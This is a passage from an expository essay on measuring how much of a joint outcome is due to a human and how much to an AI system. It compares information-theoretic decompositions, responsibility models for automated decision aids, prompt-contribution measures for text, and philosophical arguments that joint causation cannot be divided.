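Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, call such splits path-dependent and propose averaging over the possible paths. The simplest version for individual parties is the Shapley value, where a coalition's value is the uncertainty its choices remove. Janzing and colleagues also use this average. It gives the director and the AI system half a bit each in the exclusive-or case, and still 2 and 3 bits respectively in the basic case.

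The result depends on which variables one averages over. When each region has its own best plan, averaging over the region and the plan gives each party 1 bit, even though the region determines the plan. Janzing and colleagues first trace every choice back to independent sources, which in the charity model are U and V, the background factors that influence each party. If the AI system always picks the best plan, V never varies and the AI system gets zero in both orders. Their method therefore identifies what each party adds, but it gives the AI system no credit for searching for the plan.

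Averaging also requires a weight for each order. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek, 2022) studies general alternatives to the Shapley-style average, including other weightings of the orders. Ay and colleagues concede that their list of desirable properties does not single out equal weights, which they defend with a further argument from game theory. Janzing and colleagues consider the unaveraged split reasonable in at least one case, when time gives a process a unique causal order. Because the director decides first, a defender of the goal-first order could appeal to this case, but would then have to accept that the AI system is assigned the whole contribution in a sequential version of the exclusive-or case.

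The shares also depend on the number of parties in the model. Suppose a subcontractor enters a third digit, and the aid leaves from the east if the sum of the digits is odd. The last party to join always settles the outcome, so each gets a third of a bit. If the modeller treats the AI system and the subcontractor as one party, the director's share rises to half a bit.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

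Averaging divides the exclusive-or bit between the parties but hides the fact that it came from a combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, keep the combination separate. They distinguish unique information, which only one source gives; redundant information, which either source gives alone; and synergistic information, which only the two together give. For a goal and a plan:

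- I(G; Z) = unique to G + redundant
- I(A; Z) = unique to A + redundant
- I(G, A; Z) = unique to G + unique to A + redundant + synergistic

These equations explain the order effects. The party counted first gets its unique information plus all the redundant information, and the party counted second gets its unique information plus all the synergistic information. The exclusive-or bit is purely synergistic. When each region has its own best plan, both bits are redundant.

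A result can contain unique, redundant and synergistic information at once. Suppose that on any day either the director objects to a delivery, the AI system objects, or neither does, with equal probability. The outcome has 1.58 bits of entropy. In an example with this structure, Williams and Beer find that a third of a bit is unique to each source, 0.58 bits are redundant and a third of a bit is synergistic.

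The three equations have four unknowns, so one unknown needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each outcome, then averaging over outcomes. In the basic charity case, the region gives 2 bits about every outcome and the plan gives 3, so the definition makes 2 bits redundant. That leaves nothing unique to the region, 1 bit unique to the plan and 2 bits synergistic. This result is hard to accept because the region and the plan are independent and give an observer different information. The definition compares how much information each source gives, but not whether it is the same information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) also argues that the definition does not fully capture redundancy.

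A proposed further condition, the identity axiom, implies that there is no synergy when the outcome is just a copy of the inputs, as in the basic charity case. The equations then leave no redundancy either, so 2 bits are unique to the region and 3 bits are unique to the plan, which restores the 40% and 60% shares. But Ay and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Rauh and others that no measure can satisfy both this axiom and all of Williams and Beer's axioms when there are three or more sources.

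Ay and colleagues therefore don't try to measure redundancy. Their decomposition assigns a separate, non-negative amount of information to every group of sources, and it assigns the exclusive-or bit to the pair. Anyone who needs a share for each party still has to decide how to divide the pair's amount.

### Setting choices from outside

Suppose the director and the AI system both read a drought bulletin that names each of four regions equally often. The director orders aid for the region named in the bulletin. The AI system ignores her order and follows the bulletin, so it sends aid to the same region. Leaving the plans aside, the outcome has 2 bits of entropy and her orders always match it. The goal-first chain rule therefore gives her 2 bits and the AI system zero. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) uses a two-valued version of this problem to show that the ordinary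 chain rule can credit a variable that has no effect.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, replace observation with intervention. The experimenter sets a party's choice at random, independently of everything else, and measures how much information the outcome then carries about that choice, which they call information flow. In the bulletin case, the flow from the director is zero and the flow from the AI system is 2 bits.

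Information flow can also distinguish arrangements that produce identical records. Suppose a director and a trustee each send an AI system an instruction, copied from the same brief, about which of two regions to use. One system always follows the director. A second follows her only if the trustee agrees, and otherwise tosses a coin. Since the two instructions always agree, both systems produce the same records. But if an experimenter fixes the trustee's instruction and varies the director's, the flow from the director is 1 bit with the first system and about 0.31 bits with the second, as Ay and Polani calculate for an example with the same structure. They suggest using information flow to work out how far a player in a game is "responsible" for a cooperative or antagonistic outcome.

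Measuring these flows requires running the experiment or having a causal model good enough to predict its result. The flows don't always add up to the outcome's entropy. In the exclusive-or case, varying the director's digit while the AI system's digit stays random doesn't change the odds of either outcome, so the flow from the director is zero. If the AI system's digit is fixed, that flow is 1 bit. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the two flows total 0 bits when the other digit is random and 2 bits when it is fixed, but the outcome has 1 bit of entropy.

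With Ay's 2020 proposal, the terms add up to the total again. The proposal merges values of the director's choice that have the same effect in the mechanism that produces the outcome. In the bulletin case, all of the director's orders merge into one, so her term is zero and the AI system's is 2 bits. In the exclusive-or case, the party counted second is still credited with all of the information.

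In their 2012 paper, Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of a causal link by cutting it, feeding the open end random values that occur with the same frequencies as the real ones, and calculating how much the behaviour of the whole system changes. If the causes are independent, the strength of a link equals the information its cause gives about the effect to someone who already knows the other causes.

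| Measure | Basic case: director, AI system | Exclusive-or: director, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, goal first | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Average over both orders | 2, 3 | ½, ½ |
| Information flow, other choice left random | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Information flow, other choice fixed | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Strength of the causal link | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

(All figures are in bits.)

*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) discusses another interventional measure, which is based on the change in entropy when someone intervenes. Its values differ from those of information flow. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that information flow cannot separate the natural direct and indirect effects used in causal analysis. An analyst would need that separation to say how much of a director's influence ran through an AI system's normal response to her.

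Another problem with intervention is that it counts the director's choice as part of the AI system's contribution when that choice reaches the world only through the AI system. Suppose the AI system sends suppliers one order that states both the region and the plan. An experimenter who sets the whole order at random controls all 5 bits of the outcome, so the flow from the AI system is 5 bits, including the 2 bits it received from the director. The 2012 measure also gives 5 bits, because it is defined so that the strength of a link does not depend on where its input came from.

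The 2020 method of Janzing and colleagues solves this by varying only what a party adds. If train B is late because it waited for train A, the method keeps B's rule for waiting and varies only the extra delay that B causes. For the AI system, it varies the choice of plan while the system continues to pass on the director's region. The contributions are then 2 and 3 bits again, and a party that only passes on a message contributes nothing.

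That solution depends heavily on the causal model. If the trustees had chosen the region and the director had only forwarded their choice, the director would get 2 bits in a model that omits the trustees and zero in one that includes them. Even experiments may not show which model is right. In the exclusive-or case, an experimenter who sets the director's digit but cannot see the AI system's digit will find that the director's digit makes no difference to the odds. A model in which her digit has no effect fits this evidence as well as the exclusive-or model does, but it gives her zero instead of half a bit.

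### Pricing the search at each level

None of these repairs gives credit to the AI system that searched through eight plans and always found the best one. A different use of information theory does, by measuring how far a decision-maker has to move from its default behaviour. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, model an agent that begins with default probabilities p₀(a) for its possible actions. After considering the situation w, it acts with probabilities p(a | w). The information cost of the change is

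Σ p(a | w) log₂ [ p(a | w) / p₀(a) ]

If the AI system starts with eight equally likely plans and settles on the best one with certainty, the cost is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it picks a plan by rolling a die, it keeps its default probabilities and the cost is zero. This reverses the chain rule's results for the skilled system and the random one. An agent that searches by drawing options from its default until it finds an acceptable one needs at least 2³ = 8 draws on average when the cost is 3 bits.

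Genewein and colleagues extend this to decisions on two levels. A high-level choice x narrows down the options, and a low-level choice a picks one of those that remain. The best arrangement maximises

expected benefit − c₁ × I(W; X) − c₂ × I(W; A | X)

where W is the situation, and c₁ and c₂ are the prices of a bit of processing at the high and low levels. In their medical example, an automated system makes a first diagnosis and a specialist then refines it. There are six types of disease, each with its own best treatment. If all six are equally likely, choosing the right treatment takes about 2.6 bits. No processor limited to 1.58 bits can do this alone, but two levels can do it together. For instance, the automated system could identify one of three disease categories (1.58 bits) and the specialist one of two types within it (1 bit).

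The formula they use to divide this reduction in uncertainty between the levels is the chain rule again:

I(W, X; A) = I(X; A) + I(W; A | X)

*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) generalises the approach by splitting a decision into several steps and distributing agents among them.

In the charity case, the director narrows 32 options to eight and the AI system narrows eight to one. If each starts with equal default probabilities and chooses with certainty, the director's choice takes 2 bits of information and the AI system's takes 3. The shares are again 40% and 60%, but now the AI system's share comes from searching, and picking one of the eight by rolling a die would count for zero bits.

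These figures depend on the default. If training has already made the AI system 90% likely to choose the best plan, becoming certain takes only log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. Most of the work happened during training, and the company that trained the system could claim credit for it. Genewein and colleagues show that the default that requires the fewest bits on average is the agent's own average behaviour. With that default, an AI system for which the same plan is always best scores zero bits, however hard that plan was to discover.

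The division between levels also depends on the resources each level needs to process information and on how common each kind of case is. In the two-level model, all the processing moves to the level that needs fewer resources, unless that level lacks the capacity for it. When every disease type is equally common and resources are scarce, the best automated system separates heart disease from two kinds of lung disease and leaves the heart specialist to find the exact type. When heart disease becomes more common, it instead identifies the exact type of heart disease and groups the lung diseases together.

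The cost measures only how far an agent moved from its default. Genewein and colleagues account for the quality of that move separately, in the expected benefit. An AI system that starts with eight equally likely plans and settles with certainty on the worst one has a cost of 3 bits, the same as if it had settled on the best.

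## Information shares computed for human–AI work

The probabilities in the charity case are exact only because the case is invented. For real work, someone has to estimate them. Researchers have done so for work in which a machine gives advice and a person makes the final decision, and for work in which a person writes a prompt and a language model produces the text.

### Responsibility when a person has the final word

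Douer and Meyer designed their responsibility model for people who work with automated warnings and recommendations. Let Z be the action finally taken. The automation variables cover everything the machine does, including the data it collects, its analysis and the action it selects. The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action once everything the machine did is known. The model assumes no random noise inside the system, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The person's share is 1 if the action is independent of the machine and 0 if the machine's variables fully determine it. In terms of the chain rule, the measure counts the machine's contribution first and assigns the remainder to the person.

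Suppose a machine recommends "approve" and "reject" equally often. A person who always follows it has a share of 0%. A person who overrules 10% of the recommendations of each kind leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty out of 1, for a share of 47%. Overruling only 1.6% gives a share of 12%. The share climbs quickly because rare events add disproportionately to entropy.

### The weapon operator

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that detects and classifies objects and can fire on them. A fifth of the objects are targets, and the rest only resemble them. The machine and the operator each observe a different property of the object, such as its electromagnetic signature and its visual appearance. Targets have higher readings on average, but the ranges overlap, so either observer can be wrong.

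An observer's sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 classifies about 69% of objects correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 classifies about 87% correctly.

The machine compares its reading with a fixed threshold and reports "target" or "not a target". The operator then decides whether to fire by comparing their own reading with a second threshold, which is low if the machine reported a target and high if it did not. The better the machine, the further apart the operator's two thresholds should be, until almost nothing the operator sees would change the decision.

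The operator can always overrule the machine. But if both weigh mistakes the same way, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and it is close to zero when the machine is three times as sensitive. When the operator is three times as sensitive as the machine, the operator's share is almost 100%. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to rely on it.

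The operator's share rises when the machine is set to weigh mistakes differently from the operator. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is under 10% when the two weightings are similar, but 40–50% when their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. A machine set to allow many false alarms is less useful to an operator who wants to avoid them, however sensitive it is.

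The model gives the same share whether the operator must approve each shot or only has the chance to stop it, as long as timing doesn't matter. Many policies treat these arrangements as very different.

These figures assume an operator who knows exactly how good the machine is and uses that knowledge perfectly. Such an operator has a good reason to defer to a better machine, and a defender of human control could call that deference a decision. The formula assigns no credit for it, because there is no uncertainty about what an operator who always defers will do. The AI system that always found the best delivery plan lost its credit for the same reason.

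### A share of zero in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated a share of zero for a control-room operator in an Israeli dairy. A sensor alerts the operator when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator then starts an automatic wash. The alerts are correct 99.975% of the time, whereas operators estimated that their own guesses about whether a container was empty would be right 90% of the time.

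Even when an operator suspects a false alarm, the container is 99.8% likely to be empty. Checking an empty container costs about 750 shekels in delays, and washing one that still holds milk costs about 5,040 on average. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share zero.

The researchers then described to five members of staff, each with a different job, an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the incident had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held that operator fully responsible, partly because the operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier.

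Five people are too few to show how common either opinion is. But a measure supports the managers' opinion too. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1, because the milk would have survived if the operator had not started the wash. Both numbers are correct, since the loss depended on the operator pressing the button, but the operator's judgement added nothing to the alert.

### A laboratory test

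Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played quality inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it was a defective or an intact item. Defective items tended to be taller. A red or green light showed an automatic system's verdict.

The researchers controlled each student's accuracy by changing how much the two ranges of height overlapped. Half the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Every student did 100 trials with a system whose sensitivity was 1 and 100 with a system whose sensitivity was 2.3. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly practice. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

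In a second experiment, 30 students with a sensitivity of 1 used two accurate systems. One was set to the same priorities as the students. The other was set to avoid missing defects so strongly that it also flagged 65% of the intact items.

| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
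| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between the predicted and measured averages was 0.98, but a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off. In the two conditions with a predicted share of 12%, which most resemble work with a highly capable AI system, the measured share was more than 30 percentage points higher.

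The students' behaviour was closer to ideal than that gap suggests, because a small difference in behaviour produces a large difference in the share. The thresholds that Douer and Meyer report imply that an ideal student in these conditions would overrule the system in about 1.6% of trials, while the real students did so in about 10%.

The extra human contribution also made the results worse. Less accurate students using the accurate system reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, below the system's 2.3 on its own, so they would have done better by following the light. A company that set a minimum human share as a safeguard could reward this kind of mistake.

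The students judged their own contributions fairly well. On a seven-point scale, the less accurate students rated their responsibility at 4.3 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the accurate one. Average ratings across the six conditions correlated with the measured shares at 0.94. However, the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

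### Responsibility for one past event

Entropy is an average, so it can't describe a single accident. For a series of past events, investigators can estimate the probabilities from records and use the same formula. For one event, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures.

One measures how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three sets of probabilities for what was going on: one based on the machine's report alone (S), one based on the person's own observation alone (H), and one that combines both correctly (C). The person's share is

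distance(C, S) / [distance(C, S) + distance(C, H)]

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the person's observation changed nothing, C equals S and the share is 0.

In one example, a fifth of all cases are real alarms, and the machine is somewhat more sensitive than the person. The machine reports an alarm, which alone would give a 72% probability that the alarm is real. The person's observation points strongly the other way and alone would give a probability of 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's figure, so the person's share is 79%. Although the person is less sensitive than the machine, the person supplied most of the information because this particular observation was so clear.

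The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was. It compares the expected payoff of the chosen action with that of the best available action:

reasonableness = e^(payoff of chosen action − payoff of best action)

Dismissing the alarm had an expected payoff of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it. The person dismissed it and lost 20 points because the alarm was real, but dismissing it was still the best choice at the time, so the decision's reasonableness is 1.

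An investigator could use these two measures to separate a bad decision from bad luck, but both have limits. The first measure describes how an ideal person would have combined the evidence, which may not be what the real person did. An operator who ignored the screen would get the same 79%. The second measure depends on the units of the payoffs. An action that is worse by 0.25 has a reasonableness of 0.78, but multiplying all the payoffs by ten lowers the reasonableness of the same action to 0.08.

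### When the person acts first

In all these examples, the machine produces its output first and the person then decides. A person who sets a goal acts before the machine does. In the charity case, the director names a region, and the AI system then sends suppliers an order that states both the region and the plan. The order is one of the automation variables and completely determines the outcome, so H(O | automation variables) = 0. The director's share is therefore zero by definition, however long she spent choosing the region.

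The formula can also be turned round to give the AI system the uncertainty that remains once the director's choice is known:

H(O | R) / H(O) = 3/5 = 60%

The remaining 40%, the 2 bits that identify the region, goes to neither party. Both the director's instruction and the AI system's order contain these bits. Each version of the formula counts only the information that one party's variables do not determine, so neither version counts information that appears in both. These calculations are an original derivation, not a published result.

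Douer and Meyer write that their model can also be applied to supervisory control, in which a person sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary. The formula does count the interventions. Suppose the director cancels one delivery in ten at random after seeing the order. About 0.47 of the outcome's 4.97 bits are then still uncertain once the order is known, so her share is 9%. But her choice of region still adds nothing to her share, so the measure gives a director who cancels deliveries at random a larger share than one who carefully chooses every destination.

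The formula is a poor way to measure the contribution of someone whose whole job is to give instructions, because it counts only unique information, and an instruction stops being unique once the machine has a copy. That definition of unique information is consistent, but to extend the model to goal-setting, a modeller would have to count only what the AI system adds to its instructions, as Janzing and colleagues do in their 2020 method. The shares then return to 40% and 60%.

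This result also depends on the assumption of no noise. If the trucks accidentally took one delivery in ten to the wrong region, the formula would assign the director the 13% share that is due to chance.

### Measuring the prompt's share of a text

The second measure puts the person first. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* defines the human contribution to a text as

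I(x; y) / I(y)

where x is what the person supplied and y is the finished text. Here I(y) is the surprise of that particular text, and I(x; y) is how much of the surprise disappears when x is known.

A language model can supply both numbers. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The surprise of a token with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. The calculation has three steps:

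1. Run the model over the finished text without the person's input and add up the surprise of every token. This gives I(y).
2. Do the same with the person's input in front of the text. This gives I(y | x).
3. Subtract the second total from the first to get I(x; y), and divide by I(y).

For example, a text might have three tokens whose probabilities without the input are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the total surprise is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. With the input, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the total is 2 bits. The input reduces the surprise by 4 of the 6 bits, so the human contribution is 67%.

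In the charity case, "north, plan 5" has 5 bits of surprise, but only 3 bits for someone who knows that the director chose the north. The director's contribution is therefore 2/5, or 40%, the same as the director's share under the chain rule when the goal comes first. A person who prompts a language model is, like the director, a kind of goal-setter, so this measure suits the director better than Douer and Meyer's formula does.

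### Tests of the text measure

To test the measure, the researchers built a dataset covering four kinds of writing, including news. They had language models produce texts from progressively less human material, starting with a full draft to polish, then a summary, a title and finally only a subject. The score fell at each step, as it should. The measure also remained reliable when prompts asked the model to use rare words or imitate a human style.

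The researchers then compared the scores with human judgement on 1,500 pairs of texts. The annotators' judgements of which text had the larger human contribution matched the scores in 95.93% of pairs. But the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the close cases. They also showed the annotators their definition of contribution, so the high agreement shows that people can apply the definition and get similar answers, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

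A teacher or publisher often has only the finished text. For this situation, the researchers estimate the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to it:

1 − (threshold / average surprise per token)

The threshold is the highest average surprise per token that a text can have if the model could plausibly have produced it from some input. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, a text that averages 1 bit per token gets 50%, and one that averages 5 bits gets 90%. This version agreed with the annotators 92.87% of the time, even though it depends only on how unpredictable the text is.

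The full measure gave a human contribution of 92.86% for one logged example of AI-assisted writing and 16.14% for another. The language models in these tests are now old. Because the score depends on a model's probabilities, a newer model may give the same text a different score.

The paper warns that information is not the same as creativity. A person who asks a model to polish a dull 900-word draft will get a high score, because the draft makes most of the final words predictable. The score will be low if the person supplies a brilliant idea in one line and the model writes the other 900 words.

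### Copied codes and borrowed prompts

In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) tested the measure on seven language models, some much newer. They added a few meaningless codes to a prompt that gave only an article's title, and asked the model to include them in the article. A random code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so the measure gives the prompt nearly full credit for every code.

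With one model, the codes raised the average score from 55% to 75%. In a smaller comparison with the same model, titles with codes scored higher than requests that supplied the article's key ideas. With another model, an identical set of articles averaged 85% when the evaluator was given the whole prompt and 15% when the codes were missing from it.

Amin and colleagues explain this with an identity: the score for a whole text is the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by each part's total surprise. Suppose the body of an article has 400 units of surprise and a score of 0.40, and a short list of codes has 100 units and a score of 0.95. The overall score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. The codes get a fifth of the weight because they contain a fifth of the surprise, however short or pointless they are.

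The person did supply the random codes, and Amin and colleagues accept that the codes count if contribution means every bit in the prompt. They also accept that an identifier might be the most important part of a laboratory protocol. But hardly anyone who asks how much of a news story is a journalist's own work has random codes in mind. Deleting the codes before scoring wouldn't solve the problem, because names, quotations and real measurements also get extra credit for being hard to guess and easy to copy.

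Even when users are honest, a saved prompt doesn't show where its ideas came from. A person might have developed them or pasted them from an earlier conversation with an AI system. Suppose the true human contribution is 60% in the first case and zero in the second. Any method that uses only the prompt and the text must give both cases the same score. A score of 30% minimizes the worst-case error, but it is still wrong by 30 points in either case. A better language model can't reduce this error, but revision histories and authenticated logs can, because they show where the prompt came from.

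### Comparing a text with what the model would write anyway

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object that the measure starts from the surprise of a text with no context, although even a minimal request specifies the task. A person who types "write a review of this paper" therefore gets credit for making the text look like a review.

Their alternative compares a document with what a model writes from the task description alone. An AI system first breaks the document into separate claims and rebuilds it from them. A model then calculates how surprising the rebuilt version is, given only the task description. If it is more surprising than the model's own attempt, rebuilt in the same way, the procedure removes some claims and repeats the comparison. It stops when a statistical test no longer finds a difference between the two. The score is the fraction of the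 content removed. If a document has ten claims and the procedure stops with three left, its score is 0.7.

The method never scores the original wording, which helps people who use AI mainly to express their own ideas. Sharma and colleagues describe a reviewer who finds four specific flaws in a paper and asks a language model to write them up. A detector of AI-written text would flag the review, although the reviewer did the important part, finding the flaws. In tests on news articles, peer reviews and essays, their method separated documents based on human ideas from those that a model wrote from a generic request. The scores changed little when a model paraphrased the text or translated it into another language and back.

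Because of the baseline, the score measures originality relative to one model. A reviewer who reads carefully but finds only the flaws the model would have found gets almost no credit. The method also can't distinguish a person's surprising claims from those of a stronger AI system, so using it still requires some record of how the document was made.

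## The view that joint causation cannot be divided

Some philosophers and scientists think there may be no answer to how much of a result is due to the person and how much to the AI system, even with complete records of which ideas came from each. Each party's share can be measured if their efforts simply add up. But when the result depends on how the efforts combine, these sceptics say, there are no separate shares to measure, just as no part of a rectangle's area is due to its width alone.

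### Bricks, mortar and forces

The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water. He claims more generally that we can assign quantities to the causes of a single event only if those causes act independently.

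A goal-setter and an executor usually resemble the man with the mortar and the man with the bricks. In the basic charity case, neither the region nor the plan helps anyone without the other. *Comparing Apples with Oranges* describes how biologists learn to dismiss the question of whether genes or environment contributed more to one plant's height, because a plant without either would have no height.

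The philosopher Elliott Sober contrasts such cases with two forces acting on a particle in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). Suppose gravity alone would accelerate a charged particle downwards at 3 metres per second squared, an electric field alone would accelerate it downwards at 2, and together they accelerate it at 5, so gravity contributes 3 and the field contributes 2. Each figure follows from the particle and the fields around it, and would stay the same if the other force disappeared.

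Sober distinguishes the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of which cause made more difference. For the particle, both can be answered from the two forces. For a plant whose genes and environment interact, the first question has no answer, and the second can be answered only relative to a set of alternatives, such as the other genes the plant might have had and the other soils it might have grown in.

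### A delivery that reaches 20,000 people

Suppose local volunteers would reach 1,000 people if neither the director nor the AI system took part. With the director alone the total would be 2,000, with the AI system alone it would be 10,000, and with both it is 20,000. Together they add 19,000 to what the volunteers would have managed:

- The director's own part is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000.
- The AI system's own part is 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000.
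- The remaining 9,000 is a joint part, which appears only when both take part.

Everyone can accept the first two figures, but the joint part is hard to divide because removing either party would remove all of it. The director's share of the gain is 1/19, or 5%, if she gets none of the joint part, and 10/19, or 53%, if she gets all of it. The Shapley value gives her half, for a share of 29%.

The joint part disappears if we measure the result on a logarithmic scale. The director doubles the number of people reached whether or not the AI system takes part, and the AI system multiplies it by ten whether or not she does. The logarithms of these effects add up exactly, and her share is log 2 / log 20, or 23%. So whether causes add up depends on how we measure the result as well as on the causes.

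Logarithms suit someone who cares about rates of growth. A charity has less reason to use them, because they give the step from 1,000 people to 2,000 the same weight as the step from 10,000 to 20,000. It is also partly luck that the effects add up on the logarithmic scale. If the two together had reached 15,000 people, the effects would not have added up on either scale.

### Shares of variation

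Scientists often respond to this problem by dividing variation instead. They ask how much of the variation in height across many plants is associated with genetic differences, rather than how much of one plant's height comes from its genes. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with a different one, almost without anyone noticing.

The delivery example shows how different the two questions are. Imagine many deliveries in which the director and the AI system each take part half the time, independently of each other. A standard analysis of variance, which divides the average squared distance from the mean, attributes 13% of the variation to the director, 78% to the AI system and 9% to their interaction. Now suppose the AI system takes part 99% of the time and nothing else changes, including the four possible results and what the AI system does when it takes part. The director's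 share rises to 92% and the AI system's falls to 7%.

Lewontin also warns against reading a share of variation as the amount that would disappear if its source were held constant. In the first version of the example, the total variance is about 58 (counting people in thousands). If the director takes part every time, the variance rises to 81, because the AI system makes a bigger difference when she does.

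Information shares have the same weakness, since they too depend on how often each party makes each choice. Lewontin describes a biological counterpart, in which genetic variance may be small because genes hardly affect a trait or because everyone in the population has the same genes. Shares of this kind can correctly describe a population of deliveries but be wrong for any one of them.

There is an exception when effects add up. A change in one cause then makes the same difference whatever the state of the other, and an analysis of variance can reveal how the causes work. Lewontin complains that researchers often assume this without evidence, or after testing only a narrow range of conditions in which interactions barely appear. In data he cites on fruit-fly larvae raised at three temperatures, the effect of temperature on survival differed between chromosomes, and many of the curves crossed.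 Similarly, a study that tests AI systems only on routine tasks could miss how much the result depends on the user's instructions when the task is unfamiliar.

### Alternatives from outside the case

Sober doubts that a share describes a single case, because the alternatives needed to calculate it lie outside that case. A plant has one set of genes and one environment. Other genes and soils belong to other plants, real or hypothetical, and nothing about this plant shows which to compare it with.

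In the delivery example, the charity would have reached 18,000 fewer people without the AI system and 10,000 fewer without the director. But suppose it would have replaced the AI system with a rival that could reach 18,000 people with the same director. The AI system then made a difference of only 2,000 people, less than the director's 10,000, even though the delivery and the people reached are the same.

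A defender of counterfactual measures can answer that every causal claim needs an alternative. Saying that the director's choice caused the aid to go north compares it with a choice she didn't make, and few people conclude from this that she caused nothing. This is a good reply if the person using the measure states the alternative. Sober's argument still shows that a share depends on the alternative as well as on the delivery, unlike gravity's part of the acceleration, which depends only on the particle and its surroundings.

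*Comparing the Strengths of Two Causes of an Effect* (Maxwell and Sober, 2025) describes two tests of which cause was stronger. "Zeroing-out" starts from what happened and asks how much would be lost without each cause. "Adding-in" starts from a situation with neither cause and asks how much each would add. In the delivery example, removing the AI system loses 18,000 people and removing the director loses 10,000. Adding the AI system alone gains 9,000 and adding the director alone gains 1,000, so the AI system is the stronger cause on both tests. Maxwell and Sober prove that the tests can rank the causes differently when the probabilities don't follow a pattern they call monotonic. When the tests give the same ranking, people can agree on which party mattered more without agreeing on a percentage.

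### A range instead of a share

Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, asks which ways of dividing a combined effect deserve to be called causal, and proposes four conditions:

1. If the outcome doubles, so does the credit, and credit for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of the credits.
2. A cause that has no effect gets no credit.
3. A cause that always helps never gets negative credit.
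4. The rule treats one cause's power to set off another consistently with its power to prevent it.

Weitze proves that a rule meets all four conditions exactly when it gives each cause its own part plus some share, from none to all, of each joint part. The conditions therefore allow many divisions, but they exclude some popular ones, such as crediting a sale entirely to the last advertisement the buyer saw. In the delivery example, that method would give the AI system 100% of the credit because it acted last, including credit for the 1,000 people the director would have added without it.

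Weitze recommends reporting the lowest and highest credit that any permitted rule gives. For the director, the range is 5% to 53%. Unlike a margin of error, this range remains even when all four results are known exactly.

The range assumes that the AI system would have acted without the director. Suppose it acts only when she asks, although it could still reach 10,000 people if somebody else started it. The 9,000 previously credited to it alone then become joint, because her request started the system. That makes 18,000 of the 19,000 joint, so the director's share can be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

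The Shapley value also has two versions in this situation. One removes the director but keeps the AI system running, while the other lets the AI system respond to her absence, here by stopping.

| Rule | Director's share if the AI system acts anyway | Director's share if it acts only when asked |
|---|---|---|
| She gets none of the joint parts | 5% | 5% |
| Shapley value, AI system kept running | 29% | 29% |
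| Shapley value, AI system free to respond | 29% | 53% |
| She gets all of the joint parts | 53% | 100% |

In the basic charity case, neither party can deliver anything alone, so the whole result is joint and the range for each party's share runs from 0% to 100%. The equal Shapley shares come entirely from the decision to treat the parties symmetrically.

When Weitze reanalysed a well-known experiment on the framing of information, the joint effects were large and the ranges were wide. In an experiment on early-childhood programmes, the design removed most of the joint effects and the ranges were narrow. Estimating a range for an AI system that responds to requests takes care, because an experimenter who forces the system to run or not run overrides the response being studied. Weitze instead randomises who is eligible for a treatment, lets people choose whether to receive it, and assumes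 a direction for the joint effects.

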